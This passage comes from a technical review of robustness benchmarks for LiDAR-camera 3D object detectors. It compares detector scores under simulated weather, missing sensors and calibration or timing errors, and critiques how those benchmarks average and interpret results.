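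The most damaging motion fault on nuScenes-C is a wrong correction for the car's own movement, which cuts BEVFusion's mAP from 68.45 to 27.57 and TransFusion's from 66.38 to 9.01. The test adds noise of 0.02 to 0.10 to the rotation matrix, roughly equivalent to turning the scan by one to six degrees. One degree moves a point 50 m away by almost a metre. KITTI's positioning unit resolves angles of 0.1 degrees, so this fault is closer to a broken unit than an imprecise one. The experiment shows that detectors depend heavily on this correction, but not that everyday motion is a bigger problem than everyday weather.

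### Fusion under faults in one sensor and in both

Dong and colleagues also conclude that fusion detectors are more robust than detectors with one sensor. On KITTI-C this depends on which data the fault damages. Of the 19 faults that affect LiDAR-only detectors, 11 damage only the laser points and eight damage the image as well. The mean AP for each kind is:

| Detector | Sensors | Clean | 11 faults in the laser points only | 8 faults in both kinds of data |
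|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | LiDAR | 81.59 | 76.1 | 62.7 |
| PV-RCNN | LiDAR | 84.39 | 77.9 | 65.3 |
| EPNet | Both | 82.72 | 77.1 | 53.2 |
| Focals Conv | Both | 85.88 | 82.9 | 55.5 |

When only the LiDAR data is damaged, Focals Conv scores five points higher than PV-RCNN, since the clean image makes up for some of the lost information. When the image is damaged too, Focals Conv scores ten points lower. In simulated snow it scores 34.77, against 52.34 for SECOND, a simpler detector that doesn't use a camera. Over all 19 faults, PV-RCNN averages 72.6 and Focals Conv 71.3, so the KITTI-C results don't show a general advantage for fusion.

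The advantage is clearer on nuScenes-C. BEVFusion loses 10.8% of its clean mAP and TransFusion 11.5%, against 16.0% for CenterPoint, the best of the three LiDAR-only detectors there. But CenterPoint starts from 59.28 mAP, while the LiDAR-only versions of BEVFusion and TransFusion reach about 65 on clean data. Dong and colleagues didn't test those versions, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of adding cameras from the benefit of a better LiDAR network. Under the three kinds of camera noise, BEVFusion averages 64.9 mAP, about the same as its LiDAR-only version, so the noise roughly cancels the benefit of the cameras.

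Fusion detectors also differ in how much they rely on each sensor. FUTR3D, a detector that uses object queries, loses 12.9% under camera noise, compared with 2.5% for TransFusion. When the motion correction is wrong, which scrambles the laser points, FUTR3D scores 31.87 mAP and TransFusion only 9.01.

The three results on Waymo-C include the worst case for fusion, which is simulated fog. TransFusion, the fusion detector, scores 0.81 on Waymo's main metric, while PointPillars scores 0.92 with LiDAR alone and BEVFormer scores 18.50 with cameras alone. TransFusion failed when the LiDAR did, even though it had the same kind of images as BEVFormer.

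### Camera-only detectors

Camera-only detectors lose 62% to 74% of their clean score on KITTI-C, but their clean scores are only 7 to 11 AP, which leaves little room to measure a decline. nuScenes-C is the better test because six cameras and a more lenient matching rule give these detectors reasonable clean scores. On nuScenes-C, BEVFormer falls 45%, from 41.65 to 22.79 mAP, and FCOS3D falls 57%, from 23.86 to 10.26. In simulated snow, BEVFormer scores 5.73 mAP.

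Some of this fragility comes from the simulated images. nuScenes contains real rain, and Dong and colleagues scored the detectors separately on its sunny and rainy validation scenes:

| Detector | Sensors | Real sun | Real rain | All scenes, clean | All scenes, simulated rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | Camera | 41.02 | 43.95 | 41.65 | 24.97 |
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 56.00 | 54.20 | 59.28 | 56.08 |
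| BEVFusion | Both | 67.20 | 68.71 | 68.45 | 66.13 |

Simulated rain lowered BEVFormer's score by 17 points, but real rain did not lower it. For the other two detectors, the real and simulated results are close. The training data include rainy scenes, which helps with real rain more than with an artificial overlay, and the rainy scenes may have been easier in other ways. Still, BEVFormer's camera-only result reflects the image simulation as much as it reflects the cameras.

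### What an average hides

A detector that scores 80 AP on 26 faults and 0 on the last would average 77. It would rank above a detector that scores 76 on every fault, although the second detector finds most of the cars under every fault and the first detects nothing under the 27th. If the first detector failed only at the strongest level of that fault, it would average 79.4 instead of 80.

Something close to this happened with LoGoNet, a fusion detector from 2023. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RoboFusion*, averaged its scores over 20 of KITTI-C's faults and got 71.89, a little above EPNet's 70.35. On smeared moving objects, though, LoGoNet scores 14.44 and EPNet 55.78. Even the 14.44 is an average over five very different results:

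| Smear | 20 cm | 30 cm | 40 cm | 50 cm | 60 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGoNet, AP | 58.89 | 12.78 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

This table also shows how much the average depends on the chosen strengths. If the range had started at 40 cm, LoGoNet would have scored almost zero, and if it had stopped at 20 cm, LoGoNet would have scored 58.89, four times its published average for this fault. The five levels were not chosen to match how often each occurs on the road. The average across faults also gives a car sheared out of shape the same weight as rain. KITTI-C uses the same simulator and the same five precipitation rates for laser points in snow and rain, and PV-RCNN scores almost the same under both (52.35 and 51.58), so the average counts nearly the same LiDAR fault twice.

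*Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead mixes six types of fault into one validation set and computes a single AP, so confident false alarms in one kind of data are ranked against correct detections in another. SECOND scores 62.17 for cars on that measure. The single AP penalises a detector that becomes confidently wrong under one fault, but it doesn't show which fault caused the loss. The table of scores per fault, with the lowest value marked, is more useful to anyone deciding whether a vehicle may drive.

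### Pedestrians and cyclists

The headline scores cover only cars in front of the vehicle, within the 43 m or so that KITTI's moderate level allows. The results for other road users are much worse in places. For PV-RCNN they are:

| | Cars | Cyclists | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.39 | 70.38 | 54.49 |
| Average over 19 faults | 72.59 | 55.61 | 40.37 |
| Snow | 52.35 | 55.56 | 53.01 |
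| Fog | 79.47 | 4.31 | 0.67 |
| Smeared moving objects | 54.60 | 28.77 | 4.80 |

In simulated fog, PV-RCNN still finds most cars but almost no pedestrians. The other three LiDAR-only detectors with pedestrian results score between 0.05 and 3.10 on pedestrians. Neither fusion detector has pedestrian scores, so the KITTI-C results don't show whether a camera would help detect pedestrians in fog, where it would matter most.

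The pattern also casts doubt on the simulation, because real weather is unlikely to affect cars and pedestrians so differently. Snow lowers the car score by 32 points and the pedestrian score by less than two, while fog does almost the reverse. A person returns fewer laser points than a car, which could explain the fog result, but then snow should lower the pedestrian score too.

### Simulated weather and single faults

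Dong and colleagues accept that a gap between simulated and real faults is unavoidable. Their comparison with real rain reasonably supports the simulation for LiDAR and fusion detectors on nuScenes, but it doesn't cover fog or carry over to KITTI-C, where the same rain simulation lowers Focals Conv from 85.88 to 41.30 AP. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a KITTI-trained Focals Conv on real fog recordings in *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather*. It scored 4.25 AP, even at a looser overlap threshold, compared with 44.55 in KITTI-C's fog. The recordings came from a different car and country, so fog is only part of the reason for the drop, but the simulated score did not predict the real one.

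The 27 faults also omit darkness, although camera noise imitates one of its effects. BEVFusion scores 39.47 mAP on nuScenes' real night scenes, against 67.50 by day. CenterPoint, which uses no camera, falls almost as far, from 56.69 to 30.98. Much of the drop must therefore come from which objects appear in the night scenes.

Another weakness is that KITTI-C applies one fault at a time, whereas a car on a wet winter night may have spray, glare and a dirty lens together. The evidence suggests that this makes fusion detectors look more robust than they are. When Dong and colleagues added noise to the camera and the LiDAR at once, Focals Conv did worse than LiDAR-only detectors, which camera noise doesn't affect. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports the same tendency on nuScenes, where every detector it tests loses more performance when both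 sensors are corrupted than when one is.

### Newer scores, and training on the test's own faults

General-purpose data augmentation barely helped. Dong and colleagues tried three methods on the laser points. The best raised SECOND's corrupted AP by 0.84, but all three lowered PV-RCNN's by at least 4.68. Combinations of image and point-cloud augmentation lowered Focals Conv's score from 71.87 to between 25 and 55.

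Detectors trained on simulated faults scored much higher. The table gives AP for cars at the moderate level. Its averages cover the 20 faults that Song, Zhang and colleagues used, which leave out shear, scaling, rotation and spatial misalignment. Omitting these four raises Focals Conv's average from 71.87 to 74.43, so the table's averages aren't comparable with the 24-fault averages above.

| Detector | Year | Simulated faults in training | Clean | Average of 20 faults | Snow | Smeared moving objects |
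|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focals Conv | 2022 | None | 85.88 | 74.43 | 34.77 | 49.14 |
| LoGoNet | 2023 | None | 85.04 | 71.89 | 51.45 | 14.44 |
| RoboFusion-L | 2024 | The four weather faults | 88.04 | 81.72 | 85.29 | 49.30 |
| Focals Conv with BFR-CL | 2026 | Image and LiDAR faults, strengths 1 to 3 | 86.02 | 77.01 | 54.70 | 29.16 |
| RoboDistill-L | 2026 | All of the benchmark's fault types | 88.11 | 83.5 | 85.50 | 53.22 |

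*Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) introduces Boundary Feature Repair (BFR), which adds small correction modules to a finished detector and trains only those. KITTI-C results can vary substantially between groups. When Thai and colleagues reran the unmodified Focals Conv on smeared moving objects, it scored 28.20, while the original benchmark reports 49.14. BFR raised the score to 29.16, a gain of 0.96 points, which is much smaller than the 21-point difference between the two baseline scores.

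DiffFusion, He and colleagues' own detector, restores damaged images and laser points before merging them. It scores 60.31 in rain, 73.37 in fog and 82.27 in strong sunlight, far higher than Focals Conv, the detector it builds on. But PV-RCNN scores higher in fog, at 79.47, without a camera or restoration. DiffFusion's comparison leaves out RoboFusion, which scores above 85 on all three faults.

RoboFusion replaces the camera network of Focals Conv with one from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), an image model that had already trained on 11 million images. Before training the detector, Song, Zhang and colleagues took images from KITTI and nuScenes, added the benchmark's snow, rain, fog or sunlight at any of its five strengths, hid most of each image and trained the network to reconstruct the clean original. They also measured what this preparation contributes, using a partly assembled version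 of the detector:

| Fault | Original SAM | SAM after training on the four weather faults | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 57.43 | 80.68 | +23.25 |
| Rain | 54.27 | 81.68 | +27.41 |
| Fog | 68.81 | 81.67 | +12.86 |
| Strong sunlight | 82.07 | 83.48 | +1.41 |

SAM's general training helps, since Focals Conv scores only 34.77 in snow. But a large part of RoboFusion's weather result comes from training on the same simulated weather that KITTI-C uses. Under camera noise, which that training did not include, RoboFusion loses about 5% of its clean score, much like Focals Conv.

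RoboFusion's rain score is also hard to explain. RoboFusion loses less than 2 AP, while every LiDAR-only detector in the benchmark loses at least 29 because the same simulated rain damages the laser points. The preparation improves only the image side, and a camera alone rarely places a car accurately enough to meet the 0.7 threshold, so an independent rerun would be valuable. Thai and colleagues list RoboFusion's published scores but reran only the detectors they modified.

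RoboDistill, published in September 2026, goes further by preparing its image network on all the fault types in the benchmark, at strengths 1 to 5 (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*). The paper gives scores per fault but no average. Its scores average 83.5 over the 20 faults in the table and 81.9 over all 24. These averages leave out a score in the paper's KITTI-C column for the wrong motion correction, a fault that KITTI-C doesn't contain. That score repeats the nuScenes-C value and is probably a copying error. The preparation again accounts for most of the improvement in rain, where AP is 56.76 with the original SAM and 86.81 with the prepared version. RoboDistill loses about 3% under camera noise, less than RoboFusion, and its preparation included camera noise.

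The RoboDistill paper presents these results as robustness to conditions outside the training data, but they can't show that, because its image network was trained on every kind of simulated image damage in the test. The scenes may differ, but the same software produced the fog, the noise and their five strengths. The paper also tests faults whose type and strength change during a drive, and RoboDistill scores 86.10 to Focals Conv's 50.91. This test answers the complaint about fixed strengths, but its faults are again familiar kinds, such as fog, rain, snow and sensor noise. One experiment varies the noise used in training, but it measures how well the network reconstructs images, not how well the detector finds cars.

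It still makes sense to train on expected faults such as fog, and RoboDistill's scores suggest that this can work very well when the fog on the road resembles the fog in training. To test a detector on unseen faults, researchers would have to leave each fault type out of training in turn and score the detector on it. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network* comes closer to this by training all its detectors on clean nuScenes data before testing them on corrupted data, and it reports results for known faults separately.

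## nuScenes-R and MultiCorrupt: detectors that lose a sensor

The faults in KITTI-C damage sensor data but almost never remove it. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, tested the harsher case, in which a sensor returns nothing for some or all of the scene. They started from problems seen on real vehicles, such as a rainy drive where a black car returned almost no laser points while the white car beside it returned a normal number.

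Their software applies seven faults to nuScenes and Waymo data, and they call the results nuScenes-R and Waymo-R. Three of the faults are timing and calibration errors. The other four remove data:

- Narrower LiDAR view: the software keeps only the laser points in the front 180 degrees, the front 120 degrees, or none at all. Some production cars carry only a front-facing LiDAR, and a broken one returns nothing.
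- Missing object points: each labelled object has a 50% chance of losing all its laser points, which can happen with dark or wet surfaces.
- Missing cameras: the software removes the front camera, or every camera except the front one.
- Muddy lenses: the team sprayed mud on transparent film, photographed it against a white background and pasted the spots onto the images.

Yu and colleagues applied one fault at a time to the whole validation set. They tested CenterPoint (LiDAR only), DETR3D (cameras only) and three fusion designs (PointAugmenting, MVX-Net and TransFusion). PointAugmenting and MVX-Net attach image features to laser points. In the published version (2023), they added Liang and colleagues' BEVFusion, which several of them had helped to build.

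### When the LiDAR fails

The scores are mAP on nuScenes. DETR3D doesn't use LiDAR, so its score stays the same throughout.

| Detector | Sensors | Clean | Front 180° of LiDAR | Front 120° of LiDAR | No LiDAR points | Missing object points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 56.8 | 23.5 | 15.6 | 0 | 28.4 |
| PointAugmenting | Both | 46.9 | 19.5 | 13.3 | 0 | 21.3 |
| MVX-Net | Both | 61.0 | 26.0 | 17.6 | 0 | 34.0 |
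| TransFusion | Both | 66.9 | 29.3 | 20.3 | 0 | 34.6 |
| BEVFusion | Both | 67.9 | – | 21.1 | – | 39.2 |
| DETR3D | Camera | 34.9 | 34.9 | 34.9 | 34.9 | 34.9 |

Without laser points, the three fusion detectors in that test found nothing, like CenterPoint, even though all six cameras were working. DETR3D scored 34.9 from the same images. The fusion detectors also scored zero on Waymo. BEVFusion wasn't part of this test, but Essl and colleagues later measured a score close to zero for the MIT version.

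TransFusion shows the same dependence on LiDAR when the sensor's field of view narrows. It keeps 44% of its mAP when the LiDAR covers half the circle and 30% when the LiDAR covers a third. CenterPoint, which uses no cameras, keeps 41% and 27%. TransFusion's cameras still cover the full circle, but they add very little in the directions that the LiDAR misses.

Missing object points cut most scores by about half. If TransFusion could find the objects without laser points as well as DETR3D does, it would score about 51, midway between 66.9 and 34.9, though this estimate is rough because AP isn't a simple average over objects. It scored 34.6. That may be slightly low, since Liang and colleagues report 38.1 for TransFusion under this fault and 34.6 for its LiDAR-only version, but even 38.1 is well short of 51.

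### When the cameras fail

| Detector | Clean | Front camera missing | Only front camera left | Muddy lenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 34.9 | 25.8 | 3.3 | 14.3 |
| PointAugmenting | 46.9 | 42.4 | 31.6 | 40.7 |
| MVX-Net | 61.0 | 47.8 | 17.5 | 45.5 |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 65.3 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| BEVFusion | 67.9 | 65.9 | 65.1 | 65.3 |

TransFusion and BEVFusion lose less than three points even with five of six cameras missing. Yu and colleagues suspect this is mainly because the cameras contribute so little to begin with. A detector that didn't use its cameras would lose nothing on this test. Yu and colleagues report that adding cameras raises TransFusion's NDS by only 1.5 points.

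MVX-Net is the exception. In Liang and colleagues' tests, its LiDAR network, PointPillars, scores 35.1 without any cameras, but MVX-Net scores only 17.5 with one camera left. During training, laser points in every direction came with image features, so the network probably can't handle points that lack them.

Yu and colleagues also tried training MVX-Net further on the faults themselves. Training with missing cameras raised its average score under that fault from 32.7 to 45.1 and left its score on clean data almost unchanged, at 60.9. Training with a narrowed LiDAR view raised its average score under that fault only from 17.6 to 18.4, and its score on clean data fell to 54.2. They therefore left LiDAR faults out of their final training recipe.

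### BEVFusion's own tests

Liang and colleagues had more success with LiDAR faults. They trained BEVFusion further on data with a narrowed LiDAR view and with missing object points, then tested it under the same faults. The table also includes Yu and colleagues' 2023 scores for the narrowed view without this training.

| Fault | Detector | Trained on clean data only | Also trained on the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
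| Front 120° of LiDAR | TransFusion | 20.3 | 21.0 |
| | BEVFusion | 21.1 | 41.5 |
| Missing object points | TransFusion | 38.1 | 37.2 |
| | BEVFusion | 40.8 | 50.3 |

When both are trained on clean data, BEVFusion is barely better than TransFusion, even though its camera branch doesn't need LiDAR. Fault training nearly doubles BEVFusion's score under the narrowed view but barely changes TransFusion's. BEVFusion's independent camera branch makes robustness possible, and fault training trains the later layers to use it. TransFusion can't benefit much because its candidate objects come from LiDAR. Fault training may even harm it by requiring it to report objects where its input has no points. Liang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for TransFusion's small decline.

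They don't report how the fault-trained versions perform on undamaged data, so any loss of accuracy there is unknown. They also tested on the same kinds of fault that they trained on, none of which removed the LiDAR completely.

Their last test combines faults. With all laser points present, losing five cameras costs BEVFusion 2.8 points. When objects are missing their laser points, it costs 8.5 (from 47.8 to 39.3), because the detector then depends more on the images. TransFusion loses only 0.6 points in the second case, but it starts from 34.2. (The 47.8 matches neither BEVFusion figure in the table above, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

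### MultiCorrupt

*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of faults on nuScenes, with ten types at three strengths each. Darkness, excess brightness and lost images affect only the cameras. Two other faults affect only the LiDAR. One randomly deletes 70%, 80% or 90% of the points, and the other removes beams, leaving 16, 8 or 4 of the original 32. Fog, snow, motion blur and misalignment in space or time affect both sensors.

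Their measure, resistance ability (RA), is the share of the clean score that a detector keeps under fault c, averaged over the three strengths s:

RA_c = (1/3) · Σ_s (NDS_c,s / NDS_clean)

The mean over the ten faults ranks the detectors:

| Detector | Clean NDS | Mean RA | Lost images | Points deleted | Beams lost | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 72.90 | 0.865 | 0.974 | 0.925 | 0.786 | 0.806 |
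| SparseFusion | 73.15 | 0.834 | 0.954 | 0.879 | 0.689 | 0.767 |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 71.44 | 0.830 | 0.974 | 0.872 | 0.676 | 0.752 |
| TransFusion | 70.84 | 0.824 | 0.985 | 0.851 | 0.633 | 0.754 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.09 | 0.795 | 0.842 | 0.882 | 0.655 | 0.583 |

Four of the five detectors lose less than 5% when images are missing, and all five lose between 21% and 37% when LiDAR beams are missing. Deleting 70% to 90% of the points at random does less damage than removing 50% to 88% of the beams, probably because random deletion leaves a few points on most objects, while missing beams leave whole strips of the scene empty.

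These percentages understate the damage because they are based on NDS. In the nuScenes-R test with a 120-degree LiDAR view, TransFusion keeps 65% of its NDS but only 30% of its mAP. An RA of 0.63 could therefore mean that the detector misses most objects.

Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute the ranking to how closely each design couples the sensors. SparseFusion runs a separate detection branch for each sensor and merges the results late, so damage to one has limited effect on the other. DeepInteraction exchanges features between the sensors early and weights them equally, so damage to one also affects the other. TransFusion takes its object queries from LiDAR alone and is most affected by lost beams. CMT, whose queries gather features from each sensor independently, ranks first.

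CMT's lead has at least two other possible causes. Its training included sensor dropout, which hides one sensor's data at random, so it was already trained on missing data. It also takes much larger images than BEVFusion, 1600 by 640 pixels against 704 by 256, according to *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The comparison can't separate these effects from the effect of CMT's design.

Liu and colleagues tested the same five detectors and a newer one, IS-Fusion, on 16 faults, six of which combine a camera failure with a LiDAR failure. Losing either cameras or some of the LiDAR echoes did little harm, but losing both did a lot. CMT again came first, keeping 67% of its clean NDS on average. IS-Fusion had the best clean score and kept 62%. TransFusion kept 60% and DeepInteraction 59%. BEVFusion, which had beaten both of them on MultiCorrupt, came last with 55%.

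The middle of the ranking thus depends on which faults a benchmark includes. Thai and colleagues point out that benchmarks also differ in fault strengths, model versions and scoring code. They use published scores only as context and rerun the detectors they want to compare.

### Why clean training favours LiDAR

Part of the explanation is that LiDAR is better at this task. Liang and colleagues scored BEVFusion's LiDAR and camera networks separately by distance. The LiDAR network reached 76.3 mAP within 15 m, 66.1 from 15 to 30 m and 43.2 beyond 30 m. The camera network reached 41.9, 19.2 and 4.9 over the same ranges.

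Training then widens the gap. *CCF* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in MV2DFusion, a detector in which an image network and a LiDAR network each propose candidate objects. Each candidate becomes an object query, and a shared set of layers refines all the queries into boxes. After training on clear daytime scenes from Singapore, the LiDAR queries scored 67.75 mAP on their own and the image queries 18.44.

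The imbalance comes from the way training assigns queries to labelled objects. The Hungarian matching algorithm pairs each object with exactly one query, choosing the pairs that fit best overall. If the LiDAR query for a car is 20 cm from the car's true centre and the image query is 1.8 m away, the algorithm pairs the car with the LiDAR query, and training improves that query's box. Training pushes the image query towards reporting nothing and doesn't correct its position, so it is likely to go unmatched next time too.

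Over 20 passes through the training data, Wu and colleagues counted an average of 9.375 matches per sample for LiDAR queries and 0.25 for image queries, a ratio of 37.5 to 1.

The image network found objects well, and its 2D boxes were more accurate in every condition than the LiDAR network's boxes projected into the image. But it estimated distance poorly. Even its matched queries were off by an average of 1.78 m in the daytime scenes, for objects within 40 m, and by 3.01 m in rain. An error of 1.78 m is within only two of the four distance thresholds that nuScenes uses, and an error of 3.01 m is within only one.

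BEVFusion has no separate image queries, yet Luo and colleagues found a similar neglect of its camera branch, so one-to-one matching can't be the whole explanation. Any training that rewards only the final boxes will tend to favour the sensor that already produces accurate ones.

### How much of the dependence is reasonable

Some researchers think fusion should rely mainly on LiDAR. *BEVDilation* (2025) proposes a detector designed around LiDAR, arguing that errors in image depth can make a fused detector worse if it treats the two sensors alike. *DGFusion* (2025) accepts that LiDAR's depth is more reliable but treats the resulting imbalance between the sensors as a problem to solve, and cites work in which images help most with objects that are hard to detect.

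Wu and colleagues' experiments give some support to both views. They gave the image queries a separate matching step, so that they didn't compete with LiDAR queries, and tested the detector in conditions missing from its training. The separate step raised mAP from 41.9 to 42.8 in rain and from 47.4 to 48.1 in Boston, but lowered it from 42.9 to 42.1 at night, when images are poor and relying on LiDAR makes sense. The night set has only 15 scenes, so a change of 0.8 points is weak evidence. A different change helped in all three conditions. During training, they hid patches of the image and kept laser points only in those patches, so that each place was visible to only one sensor. This raised mAP to 44.5 in rain, 43.4 at night and 49.6 in Boston, with no loss on the daytime scenes.

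The best evidence that a detector could score far above zero from images alone comes from Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran the camera-only detector StreamPETR and the LiDAR-only version of TransFusion on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 objects.

| Objects found by (%) | Both | Camera only | LiDAR only | Neither |
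|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 37.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 31.2 |
| Cars | 52.1 | 5.3 | 19.6 | 23.0 |
| Traffic cones | 30.2 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 38.7 |
| Within 10 m | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 |
| 30 to 50 m | 30.2 | 7.7 | 26.9 | 35.2 |

The LiDAR detector found 60.2% of the objects and the camera detector 46.4%. LiDAR's lead grows with distance up to 50 m, but the camera detector finds more of the traffic cones. These percentages leave out false alarms and include loosely placed boxes, which favors the camera. Still, the camera-only detector StreamPETR reaches 55.0 mAP on the full benchmark. When a fusion detector scores zero without LiDAR, its design and training are the cause, because the images contain enough information to find nearly half the objects.

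### Deliberate interference

Attacks that alter the input of a single sensor have also misled fused detectors. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) reports this for the camera, and Yang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, report it for LiDAR. Small losses under accidental camera faults therefore don't show that a detector is safe from deliberate attacks.

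### Whether fusion makes a detector more robust

Dong and colleagues, who built KITTI-C, concluded that fusion detectors are more robust than single-sensor detectors. Yu and colleagues concluded the same from their averages, in the paper that also reports the zeros. The conclusion is compatible with the zeros because the faults that Dong and colleagues tested never remove a sensor completely. As long as the LiDAR returns something useful, the images can add to it, so averages over such faults favour fusion.

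Yu and colleagues propose a stricter standard: when one sensor fails, a fused detector should do no worse than a detector built for the other sensor. If it can't, they argue, engineers should run two separate networks and merge their boxes afterwards. TransFusion's mAP compares with that standard as follows:

| Fault | TransFusion | Detector using the other sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Only front camera left | 64.4 | 64.9 (TransFusion's LiDAR-only version) |
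| Missing object points | 34.6 | 34.9 (DETR3D) |
| Front 120° of LiDAR | 20.3 | 34.9 (DETR3D) |
| No LiDAR points | 0 | 34.9 (DETR3D) |

TransFusion roughly meets the standard when cameras fail or the LiDAR misses some objects, but clearly fails it when the LiDAR loses most of its view. BEVFusion with fault training does better, scoring 50.3 with missing object points and 41.5 with the 120-degree view. Both scores are above that of DETR3D, an old camera detector, but below the 55.0 of StreamPETR, a newer one. With a LiDAR this badly damaged, a vehicle would do better to switch to a good camera-only detector, if it has one and detects the fault.

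## Calibration and timing errors between camera and LiDAR

If the software has the wrong orientation or measurement time for a camera or LiDAR, the detector can receive contradictory data even when both sensors work properly. These errors are harder to notice than a dead sensor because the image and the point cloud each look normal.

### Where the errors come from

The nuScenes-R paper, *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, lists vibration and loose mounts as causes of position errors, which accumulate as a vehicle ages. *Cocoon* (2024) adds worn parts and faulty clocks to the list of causes. Dong and colleagues mention that the team behind ONCE, another driving dataset, had to recalibrate almost every day, as KITTI's team did. Even a fresh calibration contains some error, because people do most calibrations by hand (Song, Yang and colleagues, *GraphBEV*,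 2024).

Temperature probably matters less. If the top of a 1 m long, 3 cm thick aluminium roof bar is 2 °C warmer than the bottom, the bar's ends tilt about 0.09 degrees relative to each other, which moves a projected point by about one pixel.

Timing errors can come from an unstable onboard computer, an overloaded cable or a bad connection. Yu and colleagues report that, in rare cases, one sensor's data freezes for more than a minute. Even when everything works, a LiDAR scan takes 100 ms while a camera image is almost instant. KITTI's team kept this mismatch small by triggering the cameras when the lasers faced forward. If a car with cameras on all sides triggered them all at that moment, the lasers would scan a vehicle directly behind it 50 ms before or after the images were taken.

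### What an error does to a projected point

A calibration error of 0.5 degrees in yaw, the rotation about the vertical axis, shifts a projected laser point by an amount that doesn't depend on its distance. With KITTI's focal length of about 720 pixels, the shift is 720 × tan 0.5° = 6.3 pixels near the image centre and about 11 pixels at the left and right edges. If the sensor is 5 cm to one side of its assumed position, the shift is 720 × 0.05 / Z pixels for a point Z metres away, so it shrinks with distance.

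| Distance | Shift from 0.5° of yaw | Shift from a 5 cm offset | Width of a pedestrian (0.6 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6.3 pixels | 3.6 pixels | 43 pixels |
| 20 m | 6.3 pixels | 1.8 pixels | 22 pixels |
| 50 m | 6.3 pixels | 0.7 pixels | 9 pixels |

The yaw error moves about 15% of the pedestrian's laser points onto the background at 10 m and nearly three quarters at 50 m. At 50 m, a detector that colours laser points from the image would therefore colour most of the person's points as wall or road.

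A test that only shifts the sensors sideways is therefore mild. According to Yu and colleagues, Bai and colleagues tested TransFusion this way. *Towards a Robust Sensor Fusion Step for 3D Object Detection* (2023) adds rotations because an earlier test it builds on had only shifts.

### What a delay does

A 50 ms delay at a relative speed of 15 m/s displaces an object by 0.75 m, which is more than the 0.69 m lengthwise error that KITTI tolerates for a 3.9 m long car. Two cars approaching each other at 50 km/h each have a relative speed of 28 m/s, and the same delay displaces the oncoming car by 1.4 m.

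Whether the final box is wrong depends on which sensor is late. If the LiDAR is late, the box will probably be in the car's old position. If the camera is late, the laser points still show where the car is, but the detector combines them with pixels from the wrong part of the image. For a car crossing 20 m ahead at 15 m/s, the mismatch is 27 pixels.

A delay also has the same effect as a rotation error when the vehicle turns. At 20 degrees per second, a 50 ms delay causes a yaw error of 1 degree, or about 13 pixels. Software can correct for the vehicle's own motion only if the timestamp of each measurement is accurate.

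### The benchmarks and the size of their errors

| Benchmark | Position and angle errors | Timing errors |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI-C and nuScenes-C | Random noise in the calibration matrices, at five strengths | One sensor repeats its previous frame (nuScenes-C only) |
| nuScenes-R | A random rotation of up to 5° for each camera separately, plus a small shift | Half of all frames frozen, for either the LiDAR or the cameras |
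| MultiCorrupt | Rotations of 1°, 2° and 3° in 20%, 40% and 60% of the data | A frame freezes with a probability of 20%, 40% or 60% |

With a 720-pixel focal length, 5 degrees moves a point 63 pixels, ten times as far as the half-degree error above. The results for position and angle errors are:

| Benchmark and metric | Detector | How it uses the image | Clean | Misaligned | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
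| KITTI-C, AP for cars | EPNet | Lookup per laser point | 82.7 | 35.1 | 42% |
| | Focals Conv | Lookup per laser point | 85.9 | 43.0 | 50% |
| nuScenes-C, mAP | FUTR3D | Object queries | 64.2 | 63.8 | 99% |
| | TransFusion | Object queries | 66.4 | 66.2 | >99% |
| | BEVFusion | Merged grids | 68.5 | 68.4 | >99% |
| nuScenes-R, mAP | MVX-Net | Lookup per laser point | 61.0 | 50.8 | 83% |
| | PointAugmenting | Lookup per laser point | 46.9 | 43.6 | 93% |
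| | TransFusion | Object queries | 66.9 | 66.5 | 99% |
| MultiCorrupt, NDS | TransFusion | Object queries | 70.8 | 48.5 | 69% |
| | BEVFusion | Merged grids | 71.4 | 50.4 | 71% |
| | CMT | Object queries | 72.9 | 59.0 | 81% |

TransFusion keeps 99% of its score on nuScenes-R but only 69% on MultiCorrupt, even though MultiCorrupt's rotations are smaller and affect fewer frames. This is probably because the two benchmarks move different sensors. For nuScenes-R, Yu and colleagues change the cameras' calibration and leave the laser points alone. For MultiCorrupt, Beemelmanns and colleagues write the faults into the dataset's files and list misalignment among the LiDAR faults, which suggests that they rotate the point cloud. A 3-degree rotation moves a laser point 50 m away by 2.6 m, so the detector puts its boxes in the wrong place with or without cameras. A real LiDAR that tilts on its mount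 would cause the same problem, but most of the loss on MultiCorrupt has little to do with fusion.

The scores for BEVFusion are harder to reconcile. Dong and colleagues measured a loss of 0.06 mAP on nuScenes-C, while Song and colleagues, who say they used the same noise, measured a fall from 68.5 to 60.8. BEVFusion's software uses the calibration both to project laser points into the images and to place image features on the ground, so the two groups may have disturbed different steps. Until someone reruns both tests, BEVFusion's sensitivity to calibration errors is uncertain.

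### Which designs suffer most

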